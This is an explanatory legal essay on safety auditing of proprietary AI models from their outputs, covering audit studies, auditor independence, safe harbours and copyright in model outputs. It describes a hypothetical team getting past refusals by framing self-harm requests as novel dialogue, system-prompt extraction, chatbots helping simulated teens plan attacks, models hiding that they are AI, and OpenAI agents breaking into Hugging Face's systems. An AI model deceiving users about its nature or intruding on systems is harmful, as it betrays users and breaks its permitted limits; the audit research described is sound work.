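# Researcher access to the outputs of proprietary AI models for safety auditing: what the law allows, forbids and guarantees

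## What does it mean to audit a deployed AI system from its outputs?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell the use of their most capable AI models but keep the models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine each answer, private on their own machines. A customer sends a question or an instruction (a prompt) and gets back an output, which may be text, code, an image or an action on a computer. Outsiders can use the same access to test whether a model gives dangerous advice or deceives its users, by sending prompts, saving the answers and studying them. Researchers now do this on a large scale. The rules that govern their work come mostly from copyright, contract, computer misuse and trade secret law, whose authors seldom had such testing in mind. The company that makes the model (its developer) can invoke several of these rules.

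*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system against criteria fixed beforehand. An output-based audit needs only black-box access, in which the auditor chooses the prompts and reads the outputs but cannot see how the system produces them. Everyone who uses ChatGPT has this access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes two deeper levels. Grey-box access adds a deployment's records, such as its logs and its system prompt (standing instructions, usually hidden, that come before the user's words). White-box access adds the weights and the training data.

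### How such an audit runs

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the steps of such an audit. The researchers took 30 questions that 13 psychiatrists and psychologists had already graded by the risk of answering them. They put each question 100 times to each of five models by two routes, the public website and the application programming interface (API), a connection that lets a program send the prompts. A model picks its words partly at random, so a single answer shows only something it can produce, while repeating the question gives some idea of how often it does so.

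This produced 30,000 answers, too many to read, so a separate language model sorted them into direct answers and refusals or deflections. It agreed with human raters 96.3% of the time on a sample of 300. Some of the questions were harmless, so a direct answer was not always a bad one. On the questions with the highest risk grade, the models answered directly in 24.8% of API runs and 4.6% of website runs, so an auditor learns little about one route by testing the other. Other firms use the API to build products, including children's teaching tools and video games. Unless those firms add their own safeguards, their users reach the model without the website's filters.

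Single answers can mislead too. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots through an API. In each conversation, a simulated user began by disclosing suicidal thoughts. Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, and the user then declined up to ten times. The average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending help ranged from 0.01 to 9.94. In all five product lines where the team could compare two versions, the newer one gave up sooner. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be, so these figures don't establish which chatbots behaved better. The differences between versions do show how quickly an audit can go out of date. Six of the 17 models came out during the month of the study, and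 an auditor who loses access after one round cannot test the next release.

### What outputs can and cannot reveal

Harmful advice is one of several things an auditor can look for. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and an auditor can count how often a model answers them anyway. For a study published in March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, and the broadcaster CNN posed as teenagers who seemed to be planning attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots they tried were typically willing to help, according to NDTV's *Major AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan School Shootings, Bombings*.

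Auditors can measure deception in the same way. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK government's AI institute, gives a model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and has a user ask directly whether it is an AI. The 17 text models admitted it in 8% to 92% of cases. Adding one instruction to conceal it pushed even the best performers below 30%. The phrasing of the question explained more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model did (18%), which is a practical reason for auditors to want the freedom to word their own prompts.

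Bias needs a comparison between groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use a standard measure:

gap = | average score for group A − average score for group B |

No single answer can reveal such a gap, so the auditor must send many prompts. New York City already requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Goyal and colleagues worked with small classifiers that return a number, whereas a chatbot returns prose that someone must first convert into a number.

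Much of the error enters when a judge scores the outputs. In *ASSERT*, a Microsoft study of deception in conversation, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 120 transcripts (stored records of prompts and outputs) to three AI judges. One judge found 80% of them free of deception and another found 95%. Two judges whose totals were only two points apart disagreed about 26 transcripts. GPT-5.5 ranked above Claude Opus 4.7 when GPT-5.5 was the judge, but the order reversed when Opus 4.7 was the judge. A score published without its transcripts is therefore hard to check, because nobody else can score the same material.

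Cen and Alur point out that black-box audits cannot establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. They still want every auditor to have black-box access as a minimum, partly because it exposes no proprietary code and partly because the auditor is definitely observing the system's own behaviour. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, stress that an auditor with the weights can mount stronger attacks on the model than black-box access allows, and that one with the development documents can target tests better. These positions are compatible, since output audits provide good evidence that a fault exists but much weaker evidence that there is none, or of why a fault arose.

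### Three kinds of outsider

An independent researcher is someone whom the developer has not hired or selected and does not supervise. University groups, journalists and campaigning non-profits usually qualify. They choose their own questions and decide what to publish, but they use ordinary customer accounts and are bound by the same terms as other customers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported that its image generator reproduced other people's work.

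A contracted evaluator tests a model under an agreement with its developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, describes such work as a way to confirm safety claims and bring in outside expertise. The agreement can give access to a model before its release, which an ordinary account does not, but it also lets the developer set the conditions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the GPT-6 Astra model and received four. The voluntary standard AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside investigators got six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they had to keep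 to seven questions agreed beforehand and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

The label "third-party" does not show whether an auditor has the developer's agreement. NPR and the Frontier Model Forum use it for evaluators who do, while Cen and Alur reserve it for auditors the company has not hired and call the hired ones "external".

The remaining group is government institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. A government institute does not necessarily control the tests it takes part in. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes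 that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated and annotated test data for the 2025 exercise, but there is no record in those exercises of it running a model itself. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluator independent only if it can judge and publish without undue influence, has the means to run and repeat its tests, and can sustain its work over time.

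Public reporting on governments' assessments is also uncommon and limited, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), though *RealityTest*, with its open dataset, is an exception. A government official does not necessarily see more of a system than a student does. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident and needs the developer's cooperation for deeper access.

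### Freedom to test and right of access

In law, "researcher access" can mean a freedom to test a model or a right of access to it, and most disputes over it depend on which is at stake. Researchers who are free to test have no duty to refrain, so nobody may sue them for testing, but nobody has a duty to help them either. A right of access exists only where the developer has a duty to provide access. Lawyers, following the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, call the freedom a liberty and the right of access a claim-right.

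A researcher may be legally free to test an AI system and still have no access to it. Longpre and colleagues note that the leading models require an account, unlike a search engine, and that their outputs are not publicly visible, unlike many social media posts. A developer that dislikes a study can therefore cut off the researcher's access by closing the account, without going to court.

A right of access can have just as little value on its own. If a statute required the developer to give a researcher access but left in force a contract term against publishing the results, the researcher could not share what they learned.

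Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two promises that roughly follow this division: a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend accounts for it. More than 350 researchers and advocates backed the idea in an open letter in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). The technical safe harbour goes some way towards providing access, but a company that makes this promise voluntarily does not accept a duty to admit everyone.

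Developers have reasons to restrict access. People can use ordinary API access to extract training data or to train a rival model on the outputs, a practice called distillation, and Goyal and colleagues list both among the risks. A company that sees thousands of prompts about a forbidden subject also cannot easily tell whether they come from a university researcher or someone with worse purposes. Longpre and colleagues accept that this is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour, but they think independent review of applications and appeals could handle it.

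### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a team at an American university buys ordinary API access to a chatbot and accepts the developer's terms of service. It sends 20,000 prompts about self-harm and words some of them to get past the chatbot's refusals, for instance by presenting a request as dialogue for a novel. It stores all the transcripts and uses them to train a small classifier, a program that scores each answer for harm. It publishes the scores and 200 full transcripts. The developer then closes the team's account.

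Most of this is routine. Cantor and colleagues collected more answers than the invented team does, and Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, stored every message from their API tests of nine chatbots. But Cantor and colleagues did not try to get past safeguards, and they reported that their automated use of the websites complied with the platforms' terms. They also scored the answers with a ready-made model rather than training one on them. The invented team both tries to get past safeguards and trains a model on the answers, which raises questions that a more cautious study can avoid.

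| What the team does | Law that the step raises |
|---|---|
| Buys API access and accepts the terms | Contract law |
| Sends 20,000 prompts about self-harm | Contract law (usage policies); computer misuse law |
| Words some prompts to get past refusals | The ban on circumventing access controls (in the US, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act); computer misuse law (in the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act); contract law |
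| Stores every transcript | Copyright law (who, if anyone, owns an output); contract law |
| Trains a harm-scoring classifier on the transcripts | Contract terms on training models with outputs; federal preemption of such terms; trade secret law |
| Publishes the scores | Copyright law (facts as against expression); contract law |
| Publishes 200 full transcripts | Copyright law; trade secret law, if a transcript exposes hidden instructions |
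| Loses its account | Contract law; safe harbours; statutes that compel access, and constitutional limits on them |

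## Does anyone own the text a model produces?

In the United States, a developer almost certainly holds no copyright in its model's answers, because the law there requires a human author, though some passages within a transcript can still belong to someone. This matters to the invented team because the 200 transcripts it published contain thousands of sentences that no person wrote. If someone owned the copyright in those sentences, the team might need the owner's permission to publish them. Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy and distribute it, from the moment the work takes a lasting form. Unlike a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it, copyright binds everyone, so a developer that held it could sue the team, the journal that printed the transcripts and any reader who copied them.

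### The human-authorship rule

The leading American case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerns a picture. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, asked the US Copyright Office to register an image made by a system he had built, the Creativity Machine, and he named the machine as the author. The Office refused, and Thaler sued its head, Shira Perlmutter. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the refusal, holding that a work eligible for copyright must "be authored in the first instance by a human being".

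The judges drew this rule from other parts of the Copyright Act, which would make little sense if a machine could be an author. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and a registration application must give the author's nationality or domicile. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief from a later case, notes that other appeals courts had already required a human author in disputes over a wildflower garden, a monkey's photographs and a text attributed to divine beings.

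On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's case, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The refusal leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it, and the justices can still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

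The ruling is also fairly narrow. Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked alone, so the judges didn't have to decide how much human involvement would have been enough. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* calls this the main open question. Thaler also argued in court that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the judges declined to consider this because he had given up the argument while his application was before the Office. A developer that claimed its model's outputs would make a very similar argument, so *Thaler* doesn't directly rule out such a claim.

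### Why prompts alone do not make an author

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over a model's output to make them its authors.

The Office's reasoning rests on an old rule that copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. In its view, prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas" (quoted in HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI*, 2025), and the system then determines how those ideas are expressed. The Office tested this by asking an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the system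 determined the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, and added a human hand that the prompt hadn't requested.

The same gap exists with text. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare will probably get one, but the model determines the rhymes, the structure and the words of each line. The Office compares the user to someone who commissions a painting. The painter is the author even if the client gives directions and rejects several attempts.

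In the Office's view, refining a prompt many times does not make the user the output's author, as some people had argued. It compared revising and resubmitting prompts to "re-rolling the dice", since the user gains no more control over how the system carries out the next attempt. The effort involved doesn't count either, because the Supreme Court decided in *Feist* (1991) that hard work alone earns no copyright. The Office accepted that chance also plays a part in human art, such as Jackson Pollock's drip paintings, but thought that Pollock controlled the execution of his work to a degree that a prompter does not. It left open a different answer for future systems that let users closely control the expression.

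The Office's report does not bind the courts, but it matters in practice because the owner of a US work must normally apply to register it before suing for infringement. A developer that wanted to sue someone for copying a chatbot's answer would have to tell the Office that a model had generated the text, and the Office would probably refuse to register it. The developer could still sue after a refusal, but the Office could join the case to defend its decision.

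*Allen v. Perlmutter* may produce the first court ruling on whether prompts can make a user the author of a model's output. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He says he revised and entered prompts at least 624 times before he chose an image and altered it with other software. The Copyright Office was willing to register his alterations if he disclaimed the part Midjourney generated. Allen refused and sued in federal court in Colorado. *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court protected a studio portrait of Oscar Wilde. The government answers that the photographer posed Wilde and arranged the costume and light himself. It also cites a single prompt for a green owl-shaped pitcher that produced twelve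 quite different pitchers.

*Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reported that the case was still pending on 25 November 2026, with both sides asking the judge to decide it without a trial. A win for the U.S. Copyright Office might settle less than it seems to, because the government argues that the judge should defer to the Office's findings and ask only whether its decision was arbitrary or unlawful. The Office also sets aside newer image models, which let a user edit a picture step by step in plain English. A chatbot user who revises a draft in much the same way, one sentence at a time, would have a better claim than Allen to have controlled the result. Safety auditors seldom work like this, because they want to see what the model writes when nobody corrects it.

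If Allen wins, the rights will go to the people who write prompts. In an audit, the researchers write the prompts, so the developer would gain no rights.

### Could the developer be the owner?

A developer has a few possible arguments of its own, but no US court appears to have ruled on any of them for a language model. The analysis below therefore applies existing rules to a new case.

Copyright protects the software a developer writes to run its model, but it ordinarily gives the developer no right in what other people make with that software. The maker of a word processor, for example, doesn't own its customers' novels. Courts have discussed an exception. In *Design Data v. Unigate* (2017), a dispute over a program for drawing steel structures, the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit) assumed that a program's copyright might extend to its output if the program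 does the "lion's share" of the work and the user's part is marginal. The software company lost because it couldn't show this.

A chatbot that turns a ten-word question into a 500-word answer seems to fit that description much better. But the exception makes sense only where the output contains expression that a person put into the program, as when a video game displays monsters that an artist drew. An automated process produces a language model's weights, and usually nobody at the company wrote the sentences the model outputs. Developers do shape a model's tone, and they pay people to write sample answers. If the model reproduced a sample answer word for word, the developer could claim it like any other text its staff had written. General influence over style is a weaker basis for a claim, because it resembles the directions given by someone who commissions a painting, which do not make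 that person an author.

The developer can't claim the text as an employer, because neither the model nor the customer who types the prompt is legally its employee. The Copyright Act treats the employer as the author of a "work made for hire", so companies own most of what their employees write at work. Thaler also tried this argument, comparing his machine to an employee. The D.C. Circuit rejected it because the provision only gives an employer the rights in a work that a human has created.

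An output might instead be a derivative work of the model's weights, meaning a new work based on an existing one, such as a film based on a novel. The novel's copyright owner controls the right to make the film. This argument would help the developer only if the weights were copyrighted. Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that they are in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, because an automated process creates the weights and they are probably functional. The output would also have to contain some of the protected expression in the weights, but an answer about self-harm, for example, contains none of the numbers that produced it. Developers also have a strong reason to avoid this argument. Authors have sued several of them over the books and articles in their training data, and claiming that every output is a derivative of the weights would make it easier for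 those authors to claim that every output is a derivative of their work.

A developer and its customer can agree by contract which of them will hold any rights in the outputs, but they can't create a copyright that Congress has not provided for. Their agreement also doesn't bind a third party who finds the transcripts in a journal. Ownership is a separate question from whether a developer can use a contract to restrict what its customers do with outputs that nobody owns.

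### What an "if any" clause transfers

In practice the large developers don't claim to own the outputs. OpenAI's terms of use assign to the customer "all our right, title, and interest, if any, in and to Output", and Anthropic's terms contain similar words. The words "if any" make the assignment work like a quitclaim deed in American property law, which transfers whatever interest the signer has in a piece of land without promising that they have one. If the developer has no rights in the output, the customer gets none from the assignment.

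In the United States, a purely machine-written answer falls into the second category. The developer has no copyright to transfer, so the customer receives none, even if the terms call the customer the owner of the output. A researcher who relied on those terms to sue someone for copying a transcript would probably lose.

The clause still has two uses. It makes it hard for the developer to claim ownership against the customer to whom it assigned everything. It would also transfer any right that does exist, for example under another country's law. That transfer may depend on the customer's conduct, because Anthropic's terms have made the assignment conditional on the customer's compliance with the rest of the agreement. The invented team worded some of its prompts to get past refusals, and a developer could argue that this broke the terms and that the assignment never took effect. In the United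 States, the developer would still own nothing, because it had no right to the text in the first place.

### The parts of an output that someone can own

Even when a model's answer as a whole has no author, it may contain passages written by a person, sometimes the user. If a researcher writes a page of fictional dialogue to disguise a request, that page remains the researcher's work when the model repeats it in the reply. The Copyright Office applied this reasoning to *Rose Enigma*, an image that the artist Kris Kashtanova made by giving a generator her own drawing and a text prompt. The Office registered the features of her drawing that remained visible in the result, such as the outline of a mask and the arrangement of the rosebuds, but not the lighting and shading that the system had added. Copyright Alliance adds that a person can gain protection for creative edits to an output, or for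 a creative selection and arrangement of several outputs.

A model's output can also contain text written by its developer. Auditors sometimes get a model to recite its hidden system prompt. A system prompt written by employees is a literary work that belongs to their company, and a transcript that reproduces it is a copy of that work. The protection may be thin, since copyright does not cover methods or procedures, and many lines in a system prompt state a rule in the plainest available words. The auditor also can't be sure that the recital is accurate, because a model may paraphrase its instructions or invent some. Invented lines have no human author, and neither does a system prompt that the company used a model to write. A reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, is also machine-written, so hiding it does not give the developer a copyright in it.

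The rest of the protected material belongs to outsiders. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them nearly word for word, and the novelist, songwriter or programmer who wrote them keeps the copyright. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled on such a case, brought against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the infringing outputs, though the judgment was open to appeal. Someone who then publishes the lyrics can't rely on that finding, because publishing them makes a further copy.

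The Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, considered a different kind of claim about reproduced text in *Doe v. GitHub*, decided on 16 September 2026. The plaintiffs were programmers who had published code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software, under licences that generally required anyone who copied it to keep the author's name and the copyright notice. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, was trained on that code. The programmers alleged that it sometimes produced "essentially verbatim" portions of their work without the names and notices, according to National Law Review's *AI Learning or AI Copying*. They sued over this under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act rather than for ordinary infringement. That section forbids people to remove such information from a work and allows damages of up to $25,000 for each violation.

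The trial judge had dismissed the claim because the outputs were not identical to the originals. The appeals court rejected that test but still ruled against the programmers. It reasoned that someone can remove a notice only from a copy that has one, and newly generated code never had one. The programmers themselves had said that Copilot used statistical patterns to predict code in response to a prompt, and the judges understood this as learning from existing works and creating new ones. They contrasted Copilot with a search engine, which retrieves stored copies.

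The phrase "new works" doesn't settle whether a developer owns them, because the judges had no reason to ask who, if anyone, was the author. A work can be new and still have no author in law, as with Thaler's picture. The court also expressly left open whether Copilot's output infringes the programmers' copyright, as National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* explains. The programmers' contract claims are still before the trial court. The judges took their description of Copilot from the complaint, not from evidence about how the model works. That description also fits some chatbot answers badly, because many chatbots now search the web and paste in passages from the pages they find, which is closer to what the judges said about search engines.

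### Other countries' rules

Developers' best argument for owning a model's output comes from British law. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author. Whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation counts as its author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. Congress has never passed an equivalent, and the US Copyright Office advised against creating a special right for AI outputs.

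With a chatbot, the person who made the arrangements could be the developer that built and runs the model or the user who asked for the text. The nearest precedent is *Nova Productions v Mazooma* (2006), a High Court case about a video game based on pool. The judge decided that the player was not the author of the images on the screen, and that the programmer had made the necessary arrangements. A developer could cite this decision, but a user could reply that someone who requests a particular text contributes more to it than a player contributes to the images in a game.

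Section 9(3) may protect very little. British law protects a literary work only if it is original, and in *THJ v Sheridan* (2023) the Court of Appeal confirmed that originality requires free and creative choices by the author. A text without a human author seems unlikely to meet that standard. In December 2024 the government consulted on removing this protection, and its March 2026 report on copyright and AI proposed doing so. The section remains law until Parliament amends the Act.

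The European Union has no such provision. Its Court of Justice protects a work only if it is the author's "own intellectual creation", a test from *Infopaq* (2009). In a later case about a portrait photograph, the court said that an author meets the test by making free and creative choices that leave a personal mark. National courts have to apply this test to AI outputs. The Decoder reports that a Munich court recently refused to protect AI-generated images because they were too generic and nobody had reworked them, but the judge accepted that substantial human input could change the result. For an unedited chatbot answer, the European test therefore probably gives the same result as the American one.

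Chinese courts have been more generous to users. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected a picture that a man had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It found that he had put enough creative effort into choosing prompts and settings and adjusting the results, and it awarded him 500 yuan (about $70) from a blogger who had used the picture without permission. The court also ruled that the model's developer was not the author, because it had only supplied a tool and had not determined the picture's content.

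In 2025, a court in Changshu protected another AI image, while a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of a children's chair because their maker could not produce records of a creative process. In this line of cases, courts have protected users who can document their creative choices. An auditor who keeps every prompt and setting has such records, but a plain question about self-harm involves few creative choices.

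One older Chinese ruling favours a company that built its own system. In 2019 a Shenzhen court protected a stock market report written by Tencent's Dreamwriter software and treated Tencent as the owner. But Tencent's staff had selected the data and templates for that kind of article, and the company ran the program itself, without a request from an outside customer.

### The 200 transcripts

Suppose the invented team sorts its transcripts before publishing them. In 170, the model answers short questions in its own words. Another 20 contain dialogue that the team wrote for its imaginary novel, and the model repeats parts of that dialogue. In six, the model recites what appears to be its system prompt, and in the last four it prints most of a song.

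Under the US rule, nobody owns the answers in the 170 transcripts, so the developer has no valid copyright claim over them. It might still try to get them taken down, and websites that host other people's files usually remove material after a copyright notice because doing so protects them from liability. The team could send a counter-notice, and it could claim damages if the developer had knowingly misrepresented the material as infringing. The 20 transcripts with fictional dialogue raise no difficulty if the team wrote the dialogue itself rather than taking it from a published novel.

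In the remaining ten, the developer can plausibly claim copyright in the recited system prompt, and the songwriter or a music publisher can claim the lyrics. The team could black out those passages and still report that the model had produced them. It would need permission or an exception to copyright to print them in full.

Section 9(3) becomes relevant again for the 170 ordinary transcripts because they will have readers in Britain. If a British court regarded the developer as the author, an unconditional assignment would have passed the copyright to the team. An assignment that depended on compliance with the terms might not have, because the team tried to get past the model's refusals. In that case, the developer would have an arguable claim over publication in Britain for as long as the section remains in force.

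The team's own rights are also limited. It may own a thin copyright in its selection of 200 transcripts out of 20,000, if the choice involved some creativity. This copyright would not stop another group from copying the model's answers and scoring them with a different grader.

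## Are audit findings facts that anyone may publish?

Audit findings are mostly facts that anyone may publish, and this would be largely true even if developers owned their models' outputs. Copyright protects the words used to state a fact, but anyone may repeat the fact. If the invented team's developer held copyright in all 20,000 answers, contrary to the US rule that an author must be human, the team could still publish its scores. It would need an exception to copyright mainly for the 200 full transcripts. This matters somewhat in practice because British law may give a developer this copyright, and because some transcripts contain text that somebody owns even under the US rule.

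### Facts and methods

The US Supreme Court had to decide in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991) whether one company could copy the entries in another's phone book. Rural ran the telephone service in part of northwest Kansas and, as state rules required, printed a directory of its customers. Feist, which published directories for larger areas, offered to pay for the listings, but Rural refused. Feist used them anyway. Its staff checked them and usually added a street address, but 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory were identical to Rural's. Four of those were fake entries Rural had planted to catch copiers.

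Rural argued that Feist should have gone door to door or telephoned people to collect the same information. The lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed them. Copyright protects a work only if its author created it independently and with at least a little creativity, and Rural had not created its customers' names, towns or telephone numbers. The Court compared this to a census, whose takers find and record population figures. Copyright might have protected an original selection or arrangement of the listings, but putting every customer in alphabetical order is not creative.

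Rural's hard work did not give it a copyright in the facts it collected, so a developer could not use the cost of training its model to claim copyright in facts about it. The Court based this rule on the Constitution, which makes it difficult for Congress to create a copyright in such facts.

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act adds that copyright never extends to an idea, procedure, system, method of operation or discovery, however the author describes it. The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1880). Charles Selden had written a book explaining a new way of keeping accounts, with blank forms for using it. Baker later sold account books that used a similar system with differently arranged columns, and Selden's widow sued. The Supreme Court ruled for Baker. Selden's copyright covered his explanation of the system, but anyone could use the system itself, and therefore the ruled forms it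 required.

An auditor who works out that a chatbot always asks for a user's country before recommending a helpline may describe that behaviour, because it is a method. Likewise, an audit team may own the wording of its longer prompts, but it cannot use copyright to stop a rival group from running the same test.

### What an answer asserts, its wording, and the fact that the model gave it

Suppose a chatbot tells a user, in three sympathetic paragraphs, that a certain crisis line is closed at weekends. Anyone may repeat that claim, as they could if they had read it in a newspaper. Henderson and Lemley similarly point out that dictionary publishers can't control how readers use the words they look up.

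If the developer held a copyright in the answer, however, that copyright would cover the wording of the three paragraphs, and a website that reprinted them in full would need permission or an exception.

It is also a fact that this model gave this answer to this prompt on a certain day, even if the answer was wrong and the crisis line is open at weekends. Safety auditors usually care most about this kind of fact. It describes how a product behaved, like a car's stopping distance in a road test, and the developer did not write it.

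The team's refusal rate consists entirely of facts of this last sort. The calculation is simple:

refusal rate = number of prompts refused ÷ number of prompts sent

If the chatbot refused 13,000 of the 20,000 prompts, the refusal rate is 65%. Each transcript adds only a one or a zero to the total. None of the chatbot's sentences appear in the result, and nobody could reconstruct an answer from it.

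Deciding what counts as a refusal takes judgement, and raters can disagree, as they did in the Microsoft study of deception. A developer might therefore argue that the resulting figure is not a fact. But even if the figure were creative enough for copyright, the team would own that copyright, because it chose the categories and trained the classifier.

The team also had to store all 20,000 answers to count the refusals, which meant copying them. American courts have generally allowed this kind of copying when its purpose is to reach something copyright does not protect. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit allowed a company to copy whole video games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, allowed Google to scan millions of books so that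 people could search them and study how often words occurred. A team that stores chatbot answers to count refusals has at least as good a case as those companies did.

### Can something be a fact if a machine made it up?

*Feist* treats facts as things that people discover rather than create. A developer could reply that nobody discovers a chatbot's answers, because they didn't exist until the chatbot generated them. This is the hardest objection to treating audit findings as facts, and some case law supports it.

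The Second Circuit's *Castle Rock Entertainment, Inc. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc* (1998) concerned a quiz book about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The book's 643 questions drew on 84 episodes and asked, for instance, which candy a character eats while he watches an operation. They did not ask about true facts, such as who acted in the show or how many days an episode took to shoot. The court held that the answers were unlike the entries in a phone book because the show's writers had invented them, and it upheld damages of $403,000.

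The decision would help a developer when its model writes fiction. The invented team asked for dialogue for a novel, and if the developer owned the copyright in the replies, a booklet that retold their plots and characters in detail could infringe it. A refusal rate is more like the number of shooting days, because it describes how the product behaved, not the events in the story.

An auditor can't turn a long passage into a fact by writing "the chatbot replied that" in front of it. The quiz book's publisher could have said truthfully that each question reported something that had happened on television, but the Second Circuit gave no weight to the question-and-answer form and looked at how much of the writers' invention the book reproduced. The sentence "The chatbot wrote a scene in which a character hides her injuries from a doctor" reproduces very little of the scene, while a close, line-by-line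 retelling reproduces much more.

Chatbots also invent things that they present as true, such as court cases that never happened. Copyright probably doesn't protect these inventions either. The Supreme Court gave Rural no separate protection for the four fake listings it had made up and planted. In *Corbello v. Valli* (2020), a dispute over the musical *Jersey Boys*, the Ninth Circuit held that an author who presents a story as true can't later claim copyright in parts of it by saying they are fiction. A developer might answer that it never presented the chatbot's answers as true because it warns users about mistakes, but that would be a weak basis for claiming copyright in the mistakes.

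The New York Mercantile Exchange had a better argument about invented facts than *Seinfeld*'s producers could have made, because people used the numbers it invented in the real world. The exchange sold futures, which are contracts to deliver oil or gas at a set price on a later date. Every evening it set a "settlement price" for each contract, which determined how much money traders had to deposit. It used a weighted average of the last trades for heavily traded months, but a committee had to work out prices for distant months with few trades or none. A rival, IntercontinentalExchange, copied the prices to settle its own customers' trades.

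In *NYMEX v. ICE* (2007), the Second Circuit did not decide whether an exchange had discovered the prices of its contracts, as a census taker discovers a population. The judges saw a strong argument that it had for heavily traded contracts, but they were less sure about months with almost no market. Judge Hall, who agreed with the result, thought the reasoning about discovery was circular: the prices were unoriginal because they were facts, and they were facts because they were unoriginal.

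The court decided the case under the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection when an idea can be expressed in only one or very few ways. A settlement price has to be a number, and people who looked at the same trades would all have chosen one within a very narrow range. Protecting the number would therefore have given the exchange control over the idea that a contract was worth that much. The judges added that the exchange did not need copyright as an incentive to produce settlement prices, because it could not run its market without them and the law required it to record them.

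Merger would let anyone publish a chatbot's short answers, even if the developer owned the copyright in longer ones, because there are few ways to say "Yes, I am a human" or to rate a risk as seven out of ten. The point about incentives also applies, since developers already sell access to answers in which they claim no copyright. But merger would not cover three paragraphs of advice, which a writer could phrase in many ways. An auditor's need to print the advice to report its exact wording would not change this, because the same reasoning would let anyone print a whole novel as a report of what the novelist wrote.

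Two older decisions are more useful to developers. In 1994, the Second Circuit protected the used-car values in the *Red Book*, a guide for dealers and insurers, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit protected a newsletter's wholesale prices for collectible coins. *Created Facts and the Flawed Ontology of Copyright Law* (Hughes, 2007) explains that the defendant in the coin case had used a formula to turn the wholesale prices into retail prices for his website, rather than simply reprinting them. A developer could argue that an auditor who calculates averages from a model's answers is doing the same thing.

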